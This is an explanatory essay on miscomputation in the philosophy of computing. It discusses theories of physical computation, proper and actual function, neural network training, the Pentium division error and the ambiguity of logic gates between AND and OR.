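# Miscomputation and computational content in neural networks

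## Computing, malfunctioning and computing something else

Philosophers call it miscomputation when a physical system computes wrongly. The topic belongs to the philosophy of computing, which studies what a processor, a brain or a trained neural network must be like to compute at all. It is a recent topic, and Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, believes he was the first to raise it in the philosophical literature.

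Suppose that a pocket calculator, given 7 + 5, displays 13. A fault may have cut the display off from the processor, so that the calculator has stopped computing and the figures on the screen have nothing to do with the keys. The calculator may have been adding, but added incorrectly. Or it may have correctly computed a function other than addition, such as x + y + 1. The display alone does not show which of these happened. More trials help only up to a point. If the calculator goes on to give 9 for 4 + 4 and 8 for 4 + 3, the evidence that it follows the rule x + y + 1 grows, but it is still faulty as a calculator because it is meant to add.

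### What it takes for a physical system to compute

Mathematicians have had an exact notion of computation since the 1930s. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) describes a computation in this sense as a sequence of strings of letters from a finite alphabet, in which each string follows from the one before by some instruction on a list. The definition does not mention matter, and an abstract machine never breaks down unless someone defines it to. The mathematics also does not determine which physical things compute. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley 2023) compares hoping that it might to using number theory to count the clouds in the sky, which requires first deciding, on other grounds, what counts as a cloud.

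The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets out the main accounts of when a physical system performs a computation. The earliest is the simple mapping account, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1960s. It holds that a system performs a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that the physical changes mirror the computational ones. Such pairings are too easy to find. For example, a rock warming in the morning sun passes through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with "0" and T+1 and T+3 with "1", then on this account the rock has computed the sequence 0101.

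Putnam later turned this weakness into a theorem, which Chalmers (1996) reconstructs in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A finite-state automaton is a machine defined by a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. One such automaton alternates between states A and B. To show that any rock implements it from 12:00 to 12:07, Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. He labels the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on to s₇. He then defines a physical state *a* as "being in s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and a physical state *b* as "being in s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock therefore goes through *a b a b a b a*, matching the automaton's A B A B A B A. A different grouping of the minutes would match a different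 automaton, so the rock implements every automaton without inputs and outputs. The result is weaker for automata that have them, because the mapping must also match the inputs and outputs, but infinitely many automata still fit any one pair of input and output.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle reaches a similar conclusion more simply. He argues that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same structure as the program. He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. More fundamentally, he claims that zeros, ones and symbols, unlike mass, are not physical features, and that a state counts as computational only relative to someone who assigns it that role.

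If arguments of this sort succeed, nobody can fault the calculator, because whatever it displays is correct under some mapping. Piccinini finds this absurd and so rejects the premise that any mapping will do. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism* gives a milder response, that there can be principled reasons to prefer one computational description of a system even when others are also true of it. That may keep computational descriptions from being trivial, but whether the calculator erred would then depend on which description someone had good reason to use. Most philosophers in the debate have instead restricted which mappings count.

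Causal accounts require the physical states to bring one another about in the way that the computation specifies. Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock reproduces only a single run. A slightly different gust of wind might have put the rock in a different state, and Putnam's construction doesn't fix what it would have done from a state it never entered. An implementation must get every transition right, including those that never occur. Chalmers shows that this requirement is still too weak, because any object containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever it is set would implement every automaton without inputs. He therefore also requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, by Egan, likewise defends a mapping account, in which the mapping specifies the causal organisation responsible for a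 system's capacity. Causal accounts help to identify what a calculator computes. A machine that adds one to every total and a machine whose last binary output digit is stuck at 1 both show 13 for 7 + 5, but for 7 + 4 the first shows 12 and the second shows 11. The internal causes determine which machine it is, even if nobody ever keys in 7 + 4. The drawback is that everything with causal structure, including a rock, computes something, a consequence that Chalmers accepts.

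Semantic accounts add that the states must represent something. They distinguish a vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the calculator, a pattern of voltages is the vehicle and the number seven is the content. Jerry Fodor's slogan for the view was "no computation without representation". Arithmetic makes the view intuitive. Rescorla, in *Physical Computation*, observes that a computer can add numbers only if its states represent numbers, and that we built computers for such purposes. Piccinini answers that addition in a circuit is an operation on strings of numerals, which can be described without saying what the numerals stand for. Rescorla agrees with him that some computations need no content, since a machine may manipulate meaningless strings. Those who consider content essential disagree about whether a system's surroundings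 help determine what it computes. Suppose that two physically identical systems respond in the same way, one to water and the other to a different liquid that looks just like it. Externalists count two computations here because they individuate computations widely, by what lies around the system as well as within it. Internalists, who individuate them narrowly, count one.

Piccinini's mechanistic account explains computation in engineering terms, without appeal to content. A mechanism is a system of organised parts that together explain what the whole can do, and a computing mechanism is one whose function is to turn input strings of digits into output strings according to a rule. In an electronic machine, voltages close to one value count as one digit, voltages close to another value count as a second, and voltages far from both count as no digit. Processors are the parts that take in digits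 and return others by a fixed rule. The simplest are logic gates, which take one or two digits as input. Gates can be wired together to make an adder, which adds two numerals column by column and passes on the carries. The rule concerns only differences between digits, so gears or water pipes could follow it as well as transistors. Piccinini calls this medium independence. Fuentes repeats his illustration in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*: a mousetrap can be built from a spring or from a laser and a cage, but it must always act on a mouse, whereas a device that raises X to the power Y can act on anything with enough distinguishable states. Computing must also be the system's proper function, the thing it is there to do. That condition excludes planetary systems, and medium independence excludes digestion, which depends on particular chemicals.

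Whether the account draws this boundary in the right place is still disputed. Maley argues that medium independence can be read in two ways. On one reading, far too many things compute, and on the other, nobody could establish that a brain computes without first assuming that it does. For the calculator, the appeal to proper function matters more than the boundary, because it sets a standard that the calculator can fail to meet.

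### The requirement that error be possible

Piccinini lists six features that a theory of computation should have. Whether a system computes should be a matter of fact, and its computations should help to explain its behaviour. The theory should classify calculators as computing and hurricanes as not computing, and it should explain the differences in power between kinds of machine. It should also explain how a system can miscompute, which is the fifth feature on his list. He includes this because people who design and use computers spend much of their effort on preventing wrong results, and that effort would make no sense if no result could be wrong.

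By Piccinini's definition, a mechanism miscomputes when it is computing a function *f* on an input *i*, the correct value *f*(*i*) is o₁, and the mechanism outputs o₂, where o₁ ≠ o₂. For the calculator, *f* is addition, *i* is the pair 7 and 5, o₁ is 12 and o₂ is 13. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101, and their sum is 1100. If the adder's output in the last column were stuck at 1, the result would be 1101, which is 13. Piccinini stresses that timing matters too. If every carry arrived too late to have an effect, the columns would yield 0010, and the display would show 2.

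Causal and semantic accounts have difficulty explaining miscomputation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, a computer that should compute *f* but gives another output has still undergone a causal process, or manipulated representations, and so counts as computing some other function *g*. Nothing in the causal process makes computing *g* a mistake. A defender of the semantic account cannot simply borrow the notion of misrepresentation, which is representing something as being a way it is not, because misrepresentation and miscomputation can each occur without the other. A till that correctly adds up prices after a clerk has typed in a wrong one misrepresents the bill but computes without fault. *The Importance of Miscomputation* points to the reverse case as well, in which a faulty computation happens to lead to a correct representation.

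The mechanistic account does better, though the definition leaves unclear in what sense the calculator is "computing" addition when it gives 13. The encyclopedia describes such a machine as having failed to compute, or at least failed to complete its computation correctly, but these are different failures. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, insists on the difference, arguing that a machine with a broken battery does not compute, so it cannot miscompute. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, goes further and denies that any computation is ever performed wrongly. Both positions depend on separating two things that are both called "function".

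### What a system does and what it should do

The heart is the usual example. A healthy heart regularly pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps to explain how the circulation works. Pumping is what the heart should do, and philosophers call this its proper or teleological function. Its actual function is what its present physical organisation makes it do. In a healthy heart the two coincide. A heart in fibrillation quivers and moves hardly any blood, so its actual function has changed a great deal, but its proper function is still to pump. In Tucker's terms, the actual function is purely descriptive and the proper function is normative.

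A computing system's actual function is the input-output rule it follows. When the calculator's battery is flat, it follows no such rule, although its proper function is still to add. When its last digit is stuck at 1, it follows a definite rule that gives correct odd sums but makes even sums one too high. It can then be true both that the machine added wrongly, judged by its proper function, and that it correctly computed something else, judged by its actual function. Tucker takes miscomputation to be this mismatch between actual and proper function, whereas Dewhurst sees a damaged part that computes exactly as its new structure determines.

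A proper function may come from several sources. One is the designer's intention, as when a calculator is designed to add. Another is a user, who may use a device for a purpose its designer never considered. A heart may owe its function to natural selection, which favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped. Piccinini's later definition, quoted by Fuentes, instead bases function on the regular contribution that things of a type make to the goals of organisms, such as survival. A part may also have a function because of its place in a larger system, as the gate in an adder does. For systems that learn, function may also come from training, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. These sources can conflict. Tucker notes that if a designer and a user want different things from one device, it may miscompute by one standard and not by the other. Tucker also reports Piccinini's view that no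 one can give a rock the function of running a video game merely by intending it, because no rock of that kind could run one.

### Neural networks

In a calculator, somebody wrote down the rule before anyone built the machine. An artificial neural network comes about differently. It is a procedure, usually a program running on ordinary digital processors, that turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers pass through units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple bend to the total:

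a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and φ is the bend, commonly a function that leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result a is the unit's activation, which goes to the units of the next layer. The bend allows a large enough network to approximate a vast range of functions, whereas any stack of layers without it would reduce to a single weighted sum. Activations change with every input, but the weights and biases (often just called "the weights") stay fixed after training. Together with the pattern of connections, they define the network's learned function, which is the output it gives for each possible input. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next.

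To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones they want, and then change the weights in small steps that reduce it. For example, a network with a single linear unit computes w₁x + w₂y + b. If w₁, w₂ and b all start at 1, the network outputs 13 when given 7 and 5. If the wanted output is 12 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is (13 − 12)² = 1. By calculus, the loss rises at a rate of 14 with w₁, 10 with w₂ and 2 with b. Subtracting a thousandth of each rate changes the three numbers to 0.986, 0.990 and 0.998, and the network now outputs 12.85. Real training repeats such steps over many examples, sometimes with billions of weights or more. Where there is no list of right answers, as when an agent learns to play a game, training can use a score called the reward instead.

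No one writes down the function that a trained network computes. Engineers specify the network's layout, the loss and the procedure for updating the weights, and they supply the examples. More than one function may fit those examples. Suppose that in every training pair the second number is two less than the first, as in 7 and 5, 9 and 7, or 4 and 2. Weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of 0 add the two numbers and give zero loss. Weights of 2 and 0 with a bias of −2, which double the first number and subtract two, also give zero loss, but they output 12 for 7 + 4. A printout of every weight in a large network would specify its learned function completely and exactly, but a reader might still be unable to tell from it whether "addition" is a fair name for that function. Deciding which shorter description fits the network's inner workings raises the mapping problem again, and there is a triviality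 theorem for neural networks that parallels Putnam's.

Piccinini's early mechanistic account tied computing to digits, which excluded some neural networks. According to Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation*, which discusses Piccinini's 2015 book, Piccinini later widened the definition to include continuous variables, so that all neural networks compute, some of them without digits. Under the wider definition, the one-unit network that outputs 13 for 7 and 5 before its training step is computing. Its sum is wrong, but nothing is broken, since its multiplications are right and its program runs as written. A processor fault or a bug in the program that runs it could make a fully trained network display the same 13. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask what determines the function each system actually computes and what determines the function it should compute.

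## Faulty design and faulty operation in the Pentium division error

Piccinini's example of miscomputation in *The Importance of Miscomputation* is the Pentium, a mass-produced processor that Intel released in 1993. In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of certain primes when he found that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, as he recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011). Two other Pentium computers gave the same wrong value, but Intel's older 486 processors gave the right one. In December, after weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace the flawed chips, which it estimated would cost $475 million.

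The engineer Tim Coe found the standard test for the flaw, which is to divide 4195835 by 3145727. The correct quotient is 1.33382045, but every Pentium of the original design returns 1.33373907 every time. Since nothing in these chips has worn out or come loose, it is not obvious that they malfunction. To decide, one has to know how the chip divides and how the error got into it.

### Division by lookup table

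In school long division, most of the work lies in guessing how many times the divisor goes into what is left of the dividend. The 486 divided in much this way, producing one binary digit, or bit, of the quotient at a time. The Pentium produces two at a time by working in base four, with a method called SRT after its three inventors. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets it out in one line. If d is the divisor and pₖ is the remainder at step k, the chip chooses a digit qₖ from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and computes

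pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd)

The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 and so on, and the chip multiplies the remainder by 4 after each digit. To divide 1.875 by 1, for example, it can use the digit 2, which leaves −0.5, then −1, which leaves 2, then 2, which leaves 0. The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16, or 1.875. The second digit could also have been 0, followed by −2, since 2 + 0 − 2/16 is the same number. Because a negative digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too high, the chip can estimate each digit from the leading bits alone, by looking it up in a table.

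This tolerance has a limit. If every later digit were 2, they would add up to 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so the remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor. A December 1994 trade article, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, calls the method "somewhat self-correcting". That is true where either of two digits is acceptable, but Edelman warns that the method never recovers from an unacceptable digit.

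The table is indexed by seven bits of the remainder and four of the divisor, so it has 2¹¹ (2,048) cells. Cells for remainders too large to occur in a correct division are unused, and Intel filled them with 0. The cells just below the unused ones at the top should all hold 2, but in the flawed chips some of them hold 0.

Coe's test reaches one of the wrong cells in the table. Scaled to lie between 1 and 2, the dividend is about 1.0004 and the divisor just under 1.5. The first eight quotient digits are 1, then −1 six times, then 2, all of them acceptable. At the ninth step the remainder is about 3.94 and the digit has to be 2, but the table supplies 0. The chip therefore subtracts nothing and multiplies the remainder by 4, giving about 15.77. Its register holds only values between −8 and 8, so 15.77 wraps round to −0.23. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculates that a wrong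 cell in this column reduces the remainder by 4. At the ninth step, this is equivalent to reducing the original dividend by 256. The chip divides normally from then on, so its answer, 1.33373907, is the correct quotient for 4195579 divided by 3145727.

### A mistake in the mathematics or in the copying

In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff counts sixteen missing entries in the Pentium's division table, where most accounts give five. He removed the metal layers from a flawed chip, read the pattern of transistors under a microscope and reconstructed the whole table. Sixteen cells that should have held 2 held 0. Five of them cause all the errors. No division reaches the other eleven, because of the way Intel happened to fill the rest of the table. Earlier investigators had worked from wrong quotients, which cannot reveal a cell that no division reaches. For the same reason, Pratt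 could not tell whether the table had only six columns, as Coe conjectured, or sixteen, as Shirriff found on the chip.

The cause is harder to establish than the number of missing entries. In its November 1994 paper on the flaw, Intel said that engineers had generated the table correctly, but that the script they wrote to load it into the chip left out a few entries. If so, the mathematics was right and the error arose in copying. Pratt already doubted this explanation. To save time, the chip keeps its remainder as two numbers not yet added together, and for each lookup it adds only their leading bits. The result can be one cell too low in the table. Designers allow for this by lowering some of the boundaries between regions by one cell, but they must not lower the top boundary, because the entries of 2 have to reach at least that far. Pratt found that the top boundary was one position too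 low and wondered whether someone had applied the rule there by mistake.

Shirriff's reconstruction supports the suspicion. Across the whole table, the upper edge of the 2s follows the wrongly lowered line as closely as the cells allow. A script that dropped a few entries would probably not have produced that pattern. Shirriff suspects that the "script" was actually the program that generated the table, and that it contained the wrong bound.

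Janeba, in *The Pentium Problem*, mentions another claim, that someone had wrongly proved the entries would never be needed. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had been pressed to shrink a table inherited from the 486 and had relied on a faulty proof. Shirriff points out that the 486 had no such table and that the Pentium's had eight spare rows, so nobody can have been short of space. The evidence for a mathematical mistake is strong, though it comes from the chip itself and not from Intel's records.

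Intel repaired the table by putting 2 in all the unused cells rather than filling in the missing entries one by one. This removed the jagged upper edge and made the circuit about a third smaller. A table can therefore be correct for division whatever its unreachable cells contain, and the eleven harmless zeros were errors only relative to the table Intel had meant to make.

### Where the taxonomies put the fault

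Alan Turing drew the oldest relevant distinction, between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers planned. An error of conclusion can occur only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, as when a machine prints a false equation. The Pentium makes errors of conclusion. No part has failed, but its output is false if it means that 4195835 divided by 3145727 is 1.33373907.

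Later writers, including Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, treat Turing's pair as a contrast between failures of execution and failures of design. The two can occur together. Some of Intel's earlier 386 processors unpredictably multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. These were failures of execution, but Shirriff traces them to a failure of design, a layout that left too little electrical margin.

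Piccinini draws finer distinctions. Dewhurst lists his five kinds of miscomputation as relative to the designer's intentions, to the blueprint, or to what was actually built, and as due to incorrect programming or incorrect use. If Shirriff is right about the cause, the Pentium miscomputes only relative to its designers' intentions. They meant it to divide correctly but designed a table with errors, and the chip matches that table. If Intel's account of the script is right, the blueprint was correct and the chip departs from it.

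On both accounts, the chip works as Intel built it, whereas a chip with a transistor that burned out after sale would not. The Pentium has a circuit for detecting such faults, which reads every address in the table and condenses the results into a 13-bit checksum. Flawed chips passed this test because it only checks that the table holds the values Intel intended, and Shirriff notes the irony that those values were wrong.

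Nicely came across the two remaining kinds of error while he was looking for the fault. He had first noticed a wrong count of primes in June 1994 and suspected his own program. He then found that his compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, produced faulty code at certain settings, which was a programming error by its makers. On one occasion the wrong reciprocal appeared even though he thought he had switched off the Pentium's division hardware. He later concluded that he had not switched it off properly, which was an error of use. He was not certain that the chip was to blame until 22 October, after he had tried other languages, another make of motherboard and a third Pentium in a shop.

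Fresco and Primiero, in *Miscomputation* (2013), sort errors by the stage of development at which they arise and by their character. Buda and colleagues summarise the four headings:

- Mistakes are conceptual errors, which arise when the people responsible for one stage misunderstand those responsible for another.
- Failures are material errors, such as a badly formulated requirement or an algorithm that carries out a good one poorly.
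- Slips are errors of syntax or meaning in the code, which programming tools now usually catch.
- Operational malfunctions are hardware failures while a program is running.

On Shirriff's account, lowering the wrong boundary was a conceptual error, so it comes closest to a mistake. The resulting table was a failure because it implemented a sound method poorly. An error in Intel's script would also have been a failure, or perhaps a slip that nobody caught. On either explanation, the Pentium error was not an operational malfunction. It still belongs in the taxonomy because Fresco and Primiero hold that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one type of miscomputation. They attribute design errors to the designers rather than the machine.

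### Faults that every copy shares

If design errors are always the designer's fault, it may seem that a copy of the design cannot malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) defend this conclusion for programs in *On malfunctioning software*. By their definition, an artefact is dysfunctional if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. They imagine a programmer who means to multiply x by y but writes a program that adds them. Every copy adds, and no copy does worse than the others, so none is dysfunctional, and the right standard for each is addition. If a scratched disc corrupts one copy, the fault is in the disc. They concede only that a whole type of program may "misfunction" in a loose sense, by producing a harmful side effect that a comparable program avoids.

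They treat hardware differently, because one screwdriver or starter motor can wear out while others of its type still work. But their argument also applies to the Pentium's table, since every copy has the same wrong cells. They make the same point about cameras. If every camera of one model failed to take pictures, the model would be badly designed, but no single camera would be dysfunctional unless one compared it with cameras in general. The Pentium does fall short when compared with processors in general, because the 486 computes Nicely's reciprocal correctly.

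Whether a chip counts as dysfunctional depends on what it is compared with as well as on the chip itself, so the classification can change when the chip has not. In early November 1994 Intel sent Nicely two corrected Pentiums. If flawed and corrected chips count as one type, the flawed ones became dysfunctional around then, because one could now expect better of a Pentium, but if each version is its own type, they never became dysfunctional. Floridi and colleagues accept this relativity and say that their definition applies only once someone has chosen a level of description.

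de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't software malfunction?*, reject the conclusion about software because of what it presupposes. It assumes that engineers have complete control over their programs, and that a program is self-contained, so that it alone fixes how a machine running it will behave. They reply that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault, and that many parties now have a hand in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

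One disputed case is a patch for the online game EVE Online, released around 2008. It used a file with the same name as a Windows start-up file, and several thousand computers would not start after it was installed. Floridi and colleagues consider this a design error in the patch. As Buda and colleagues read them, de Haas and Houkes partly blame the Windows engineers, whose system allowed the file to be deleted. Buda and colleagues object that this only shifts the blame from one group of engineers to another. In their own theory, users and others help determine what counts as correct, along with the specification.

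The Pentium supports only the half of the challenge that concerns complete control. Intel lacked such control, because its testing before release missed an error that affects about one random division in nine billion. Pratt adds that testers will not write a test for a table cell they believe is unreachable. But the error would still be one of design even if nobody could have been expected to find it. The argument from self-containedness is stronger, though it hardly applies to the Pentium, because Intel built the lookup table permanently into the silicon.

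### A chip that works as built

Dewhurst objected in 2014 that design errors should not count as miscomputations, at least on the mechanistic account. Dewhurst's 2020 paper restates the argument and extends it to physical breakdowns. A computing mechanism understands neither the rules it follows nor what its digits mean. It should therefore be judged by the design it embodies, whatever its designer intended. If it works physically, it meets that standard, and any error belongs to its designer, manufacturer, programmer or user.

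The flawed Pentium fits this description well. At the ninth step of Coe's test, the chip looks up a cell that holds 0 and uses that 0, as designed. The remedy also fits. Replacing a broken part with an identical new one solves the problem, but replacing a flawed Pentium with another of the same version would not have corrected the error, so Intel had to change the design.

The phrase "the design it actually embodies" is less clear. If it means the pattern of transistors, the chip has no fault. But the chip also embodies an SRT divider, whose other circuits work correctly only while the remainder is no larger in magnitude than 8/3 of the divisor. The table's role is to supply digits that keep the remainder in this range, and five of its cells fail to do so. The jump from 15.77 to −0.23 is not a step in any method of division. One can therefore say that the table fails in its role without asking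 what anyone at Intel intended. Dewhurst could answer that the table has this role only if the whole circuit is for dividing, and that one could equally describe the circuit as being for whatever function it does compute.

### What a machine's behaviour leaves open

Saul Kripke raised the underlying problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he asks what makes it true that a person who uses the word "plus" means addition, and not some function that matches addition on every sum so far and differs on later ones. He argues that building a machine to embody the intended function would not settle the question. A physical machine accepts only finitely many inputs, and infinitely many functions agree on those and differ elsewhere. It can also break down when wires melt or gears slip, and then give answers that are not values of the function it was built for. To count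 these answers as breakdowns, one must already know what the machine was supposed to do. Kripke thinks that only the designer's intentions can settle that, since a designer who wanted the gears to slip would regard the same answers as correct.

When a commenter on *The Importance of Miscomputation* asked about Kripke, Piccinini replied that Kripke was writing about people, and that some philosophers think it is a category mistake to say that a computer follows a rule. He still thought the connection was worth exploring.

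The Pentium comes close to being a real case of Kripke's problem. Let D* be the function that gives the true quotient for nearly all pairs of numbers and, for the rest, whatever the flawed table produces. Pratt estimated that a chip continuously dividing random inputs would reach a pair on which D* and division differ about once every 75 minutes. Until 1994, all the behaviour that Pentium owners had noticed was consistent with both functions. On Coe's test the chip returns the value of D*, but this does not rule out division, because one can still say that the chip is a divider that breaks down on rare inputs.

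Inspecting the chip's circuitry settles more than observing its outputs, because it shows that the deviation comes from fixed cells in a table that is the same in every copy, not from a part that occasionally fails. The chip's actual function is therefore D*, and it computes D* correctly. But inspection does not show that D* is the wrong function. Shirriff identified sixteen cells as wrong by comparing them with the bounds that division requires. If Intel had wanted D*, the five cells that cause the errors would have been right. Division is the chip's proper function because Intel intended it, the chip was meant to follow an industry standard for arithmetic, and customers bought it for that purpose. Judged as a divider, the chip gives wrong answers on rare inputs. Those answers are wrong only because of facts outside the chip, as Kripke's argument would lead one to expect.

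In *Kripke on Functionalism and Automata* (1987), Edward Stabler replies that the usual account of computing needs only a small addition. A system computes a function if it would produce the function's values were it to go on operating normally for long enough. This handles melting wires, since a machine whose wires are melting is not operating normally. But a flawed Pentium returns 1.33373907 even when it operates normally, because the error is in its design. On Stabler's account, the chip therefore computes a definite function, D*, and has never computed division, which is what Intel's customers expected it to do.

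Jeff Buechner, who defends Kripke in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), objects that nobody can say which conditions are normal for a machine without first assuming which function it is supposed to compute. Intel's faulty 386 chips illustrate the objection better than the Pentium does. They multiplied 32-bit numbers correctly under some conditions and incorrectly under others, and only someone who already takes them to be 32-bit multipliers has a reason to call the first conditions normal. Intel kept selling the chips, labeled for 16-bit software, and after that they were not supposed to multiply 32-bit numbers.

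## A logic gate, working and damaged

Shirriff settled what the Pentium actually computes when he read its division table off the silicon, which left only the question of what it should compute. Philosophers disagree about both questions for a single logic gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. For some gates, no measurement of the gate, with a voltmeter or anything else, can settle which of the two it is.

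### One device, two gates

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes an electronic device with two inputs and one output. Its output voltage is high (7 to 10 volts) if both inputs are high, low (0 to 3 volts) if both are low, and medium (4 to 6 volts) otherwise. To describe the device as a logic gate, one has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, and one can group the medium range with either the low or the high range.

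| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Medium counted as 0 | Medium counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 V | 7–10 V | 7–10 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7–10 V | 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7–10 V | 0–3 V | 4–6 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4–6 V | 7–10 V | 4–6 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4–6 V | 0–3 V | 4–6 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0–3 V | 7–10 V | 4–6 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
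| 0–3 V | 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0–3 V | 0–3 V | 0–3 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If medium counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If medium counts as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. If each of the three ranges counts as a separate digit, the device computes a function of those digits that is neither AND nor OR.

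This result is far more modest than Putnam's proof about the rock. Putnam had to group unrelated states from different minutes, whereas Shagrir groups neighbouring voltages at the same place and time. The device would also respond as the table shows to inputs it never receives, so it meets the causal requirements that Chalmers added to exclude the rock. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir note in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that Chalmers accepts the consequence that some systems perform more than one computation, and does not find it alarming.

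They also distinguish regrouping voltages from relabelling them. An ordinary gate with only two voltage ranges might output the high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1, this is an AND gate. If high stands for 0, the same gate with the same ranges is an OR gate, because it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Relabelling can also turn addition into multiplication. If each number x in an adder stands for 2ˣ, the sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes the product 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules multiply in much the same way.

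Regrouping voltages can change which function a device computes in ways that relabelling cannot. No exchange of 0 and 1 turns OR into exclusive OR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, but Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device that computes either function depending on how its three voltage ranges are grouped. Another of their devices outputs the product of its two input voltages, both below 1 volt. Someone who reads the voltages finely will call it a multiplier, while someone who counts voltages above half a volt as 1 and those below as 0 will call it an AND gate.

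Piccinini regards relabelling as something observers do, which makes no difference to how a system works. But he thinks the right grouping needs an explanation, and most of the debate has been about that.

### What decides between AND and OR

Shagrir distinguishes implementing a function from computing it. According to Shagrir, the device implements AND, OR and the three-digit function all at once, but which of them it computes depends on the content of its states, meaning what they represent. The philosopher Mark Sprevak also appeals to content. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) discusses a version of the example in which the device drives a robotic arm. A low output leaves the arm between 0 and 45 degrees, a medium output moves it to between 45 and 90, and a high output moves it further. The device computes AND if low and medium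 outputs both represent "no movement", and OR if medium and high outputs both represent "movement".

Critics object that content makes no difference to what the voltages do, since a calculator would run the same way if its digits stood for apples and oranges. Shagrir agrees, and accepts that the calculator would still perform the same computation. He replies that some other changes of content alter which physical states belong together, and that those changes do alter the computation. A process can belong to a type because of its content even if content has no influence on how the process runs.

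Piccinini instead determines what the gate computes from the system around it. If the rest of the circuit responds in the same way to low and medium voltages, the gate is an AND gate in that circuit, whatever the voltages mean. Tucker questions the underlying assumption that a part can have no more digits than the whole it belongs to. Suppose one part responds differently to voltages below 2.5 volts, from 2.5 to 5, and above 5, and feeds a second part that responds only to whether its input is above 5. Together, the two parts distinguish only two ranges. Tucker sees no reason to deny that the first part has three digits just because the second part doesn't distinguish between two of them.

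The robotic arm raises a different difficulty. Piccinini thinks a system's surroundings can determine what it computes only as far out as its sensors and effectors, which in an animal are the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco and colleagues object that the arm moves through the same angles whether the device is computing AND or OR, so nothing within that boundary determines which one it computes. Piccinini could answer that it computes neither, because he thinks people usually use a computing system for its maximal task, which uses every distinction the system can make and would here be the three-digit function. Fresco and colleagues doubt that systems always work at their maximal task. A processor's arithmetic unit typically has more inputs than it needs to select among its operations, and natural selection doesn't guarantee an optimal design.

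Their own proposal is to look still further out, at what the system's behaviour achieves. They illustrate this, without appealing to representation, with an imagined plankton that has two light sensors. It drifts when both are dark, swims upwards when both receive bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. If this behaviour evolved because it brought the plankton up to food near the surface, only upward movement matters, and the system that controls its swimming computes AND. If it evolved because it moved the plankton away from its competitors whenever there was any light, sideways movement matters as well, and the same system computes OR.

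Fresco and colleagues agree that looking inside the plankton can be enough to settle whether sideways movement counts as 0 or 1, since another part that uses the result may respond to it as one or the other. But they point out that this other part may be ambiguous in the same way. They also accept a surprising consequence of their view. Suppose that half the plankton move to another region, where the part that used the result no longer depends on it, and they still thrive. The system that controls swimming then computes in the old waters but not in the new ones, though nothing in it has changed.

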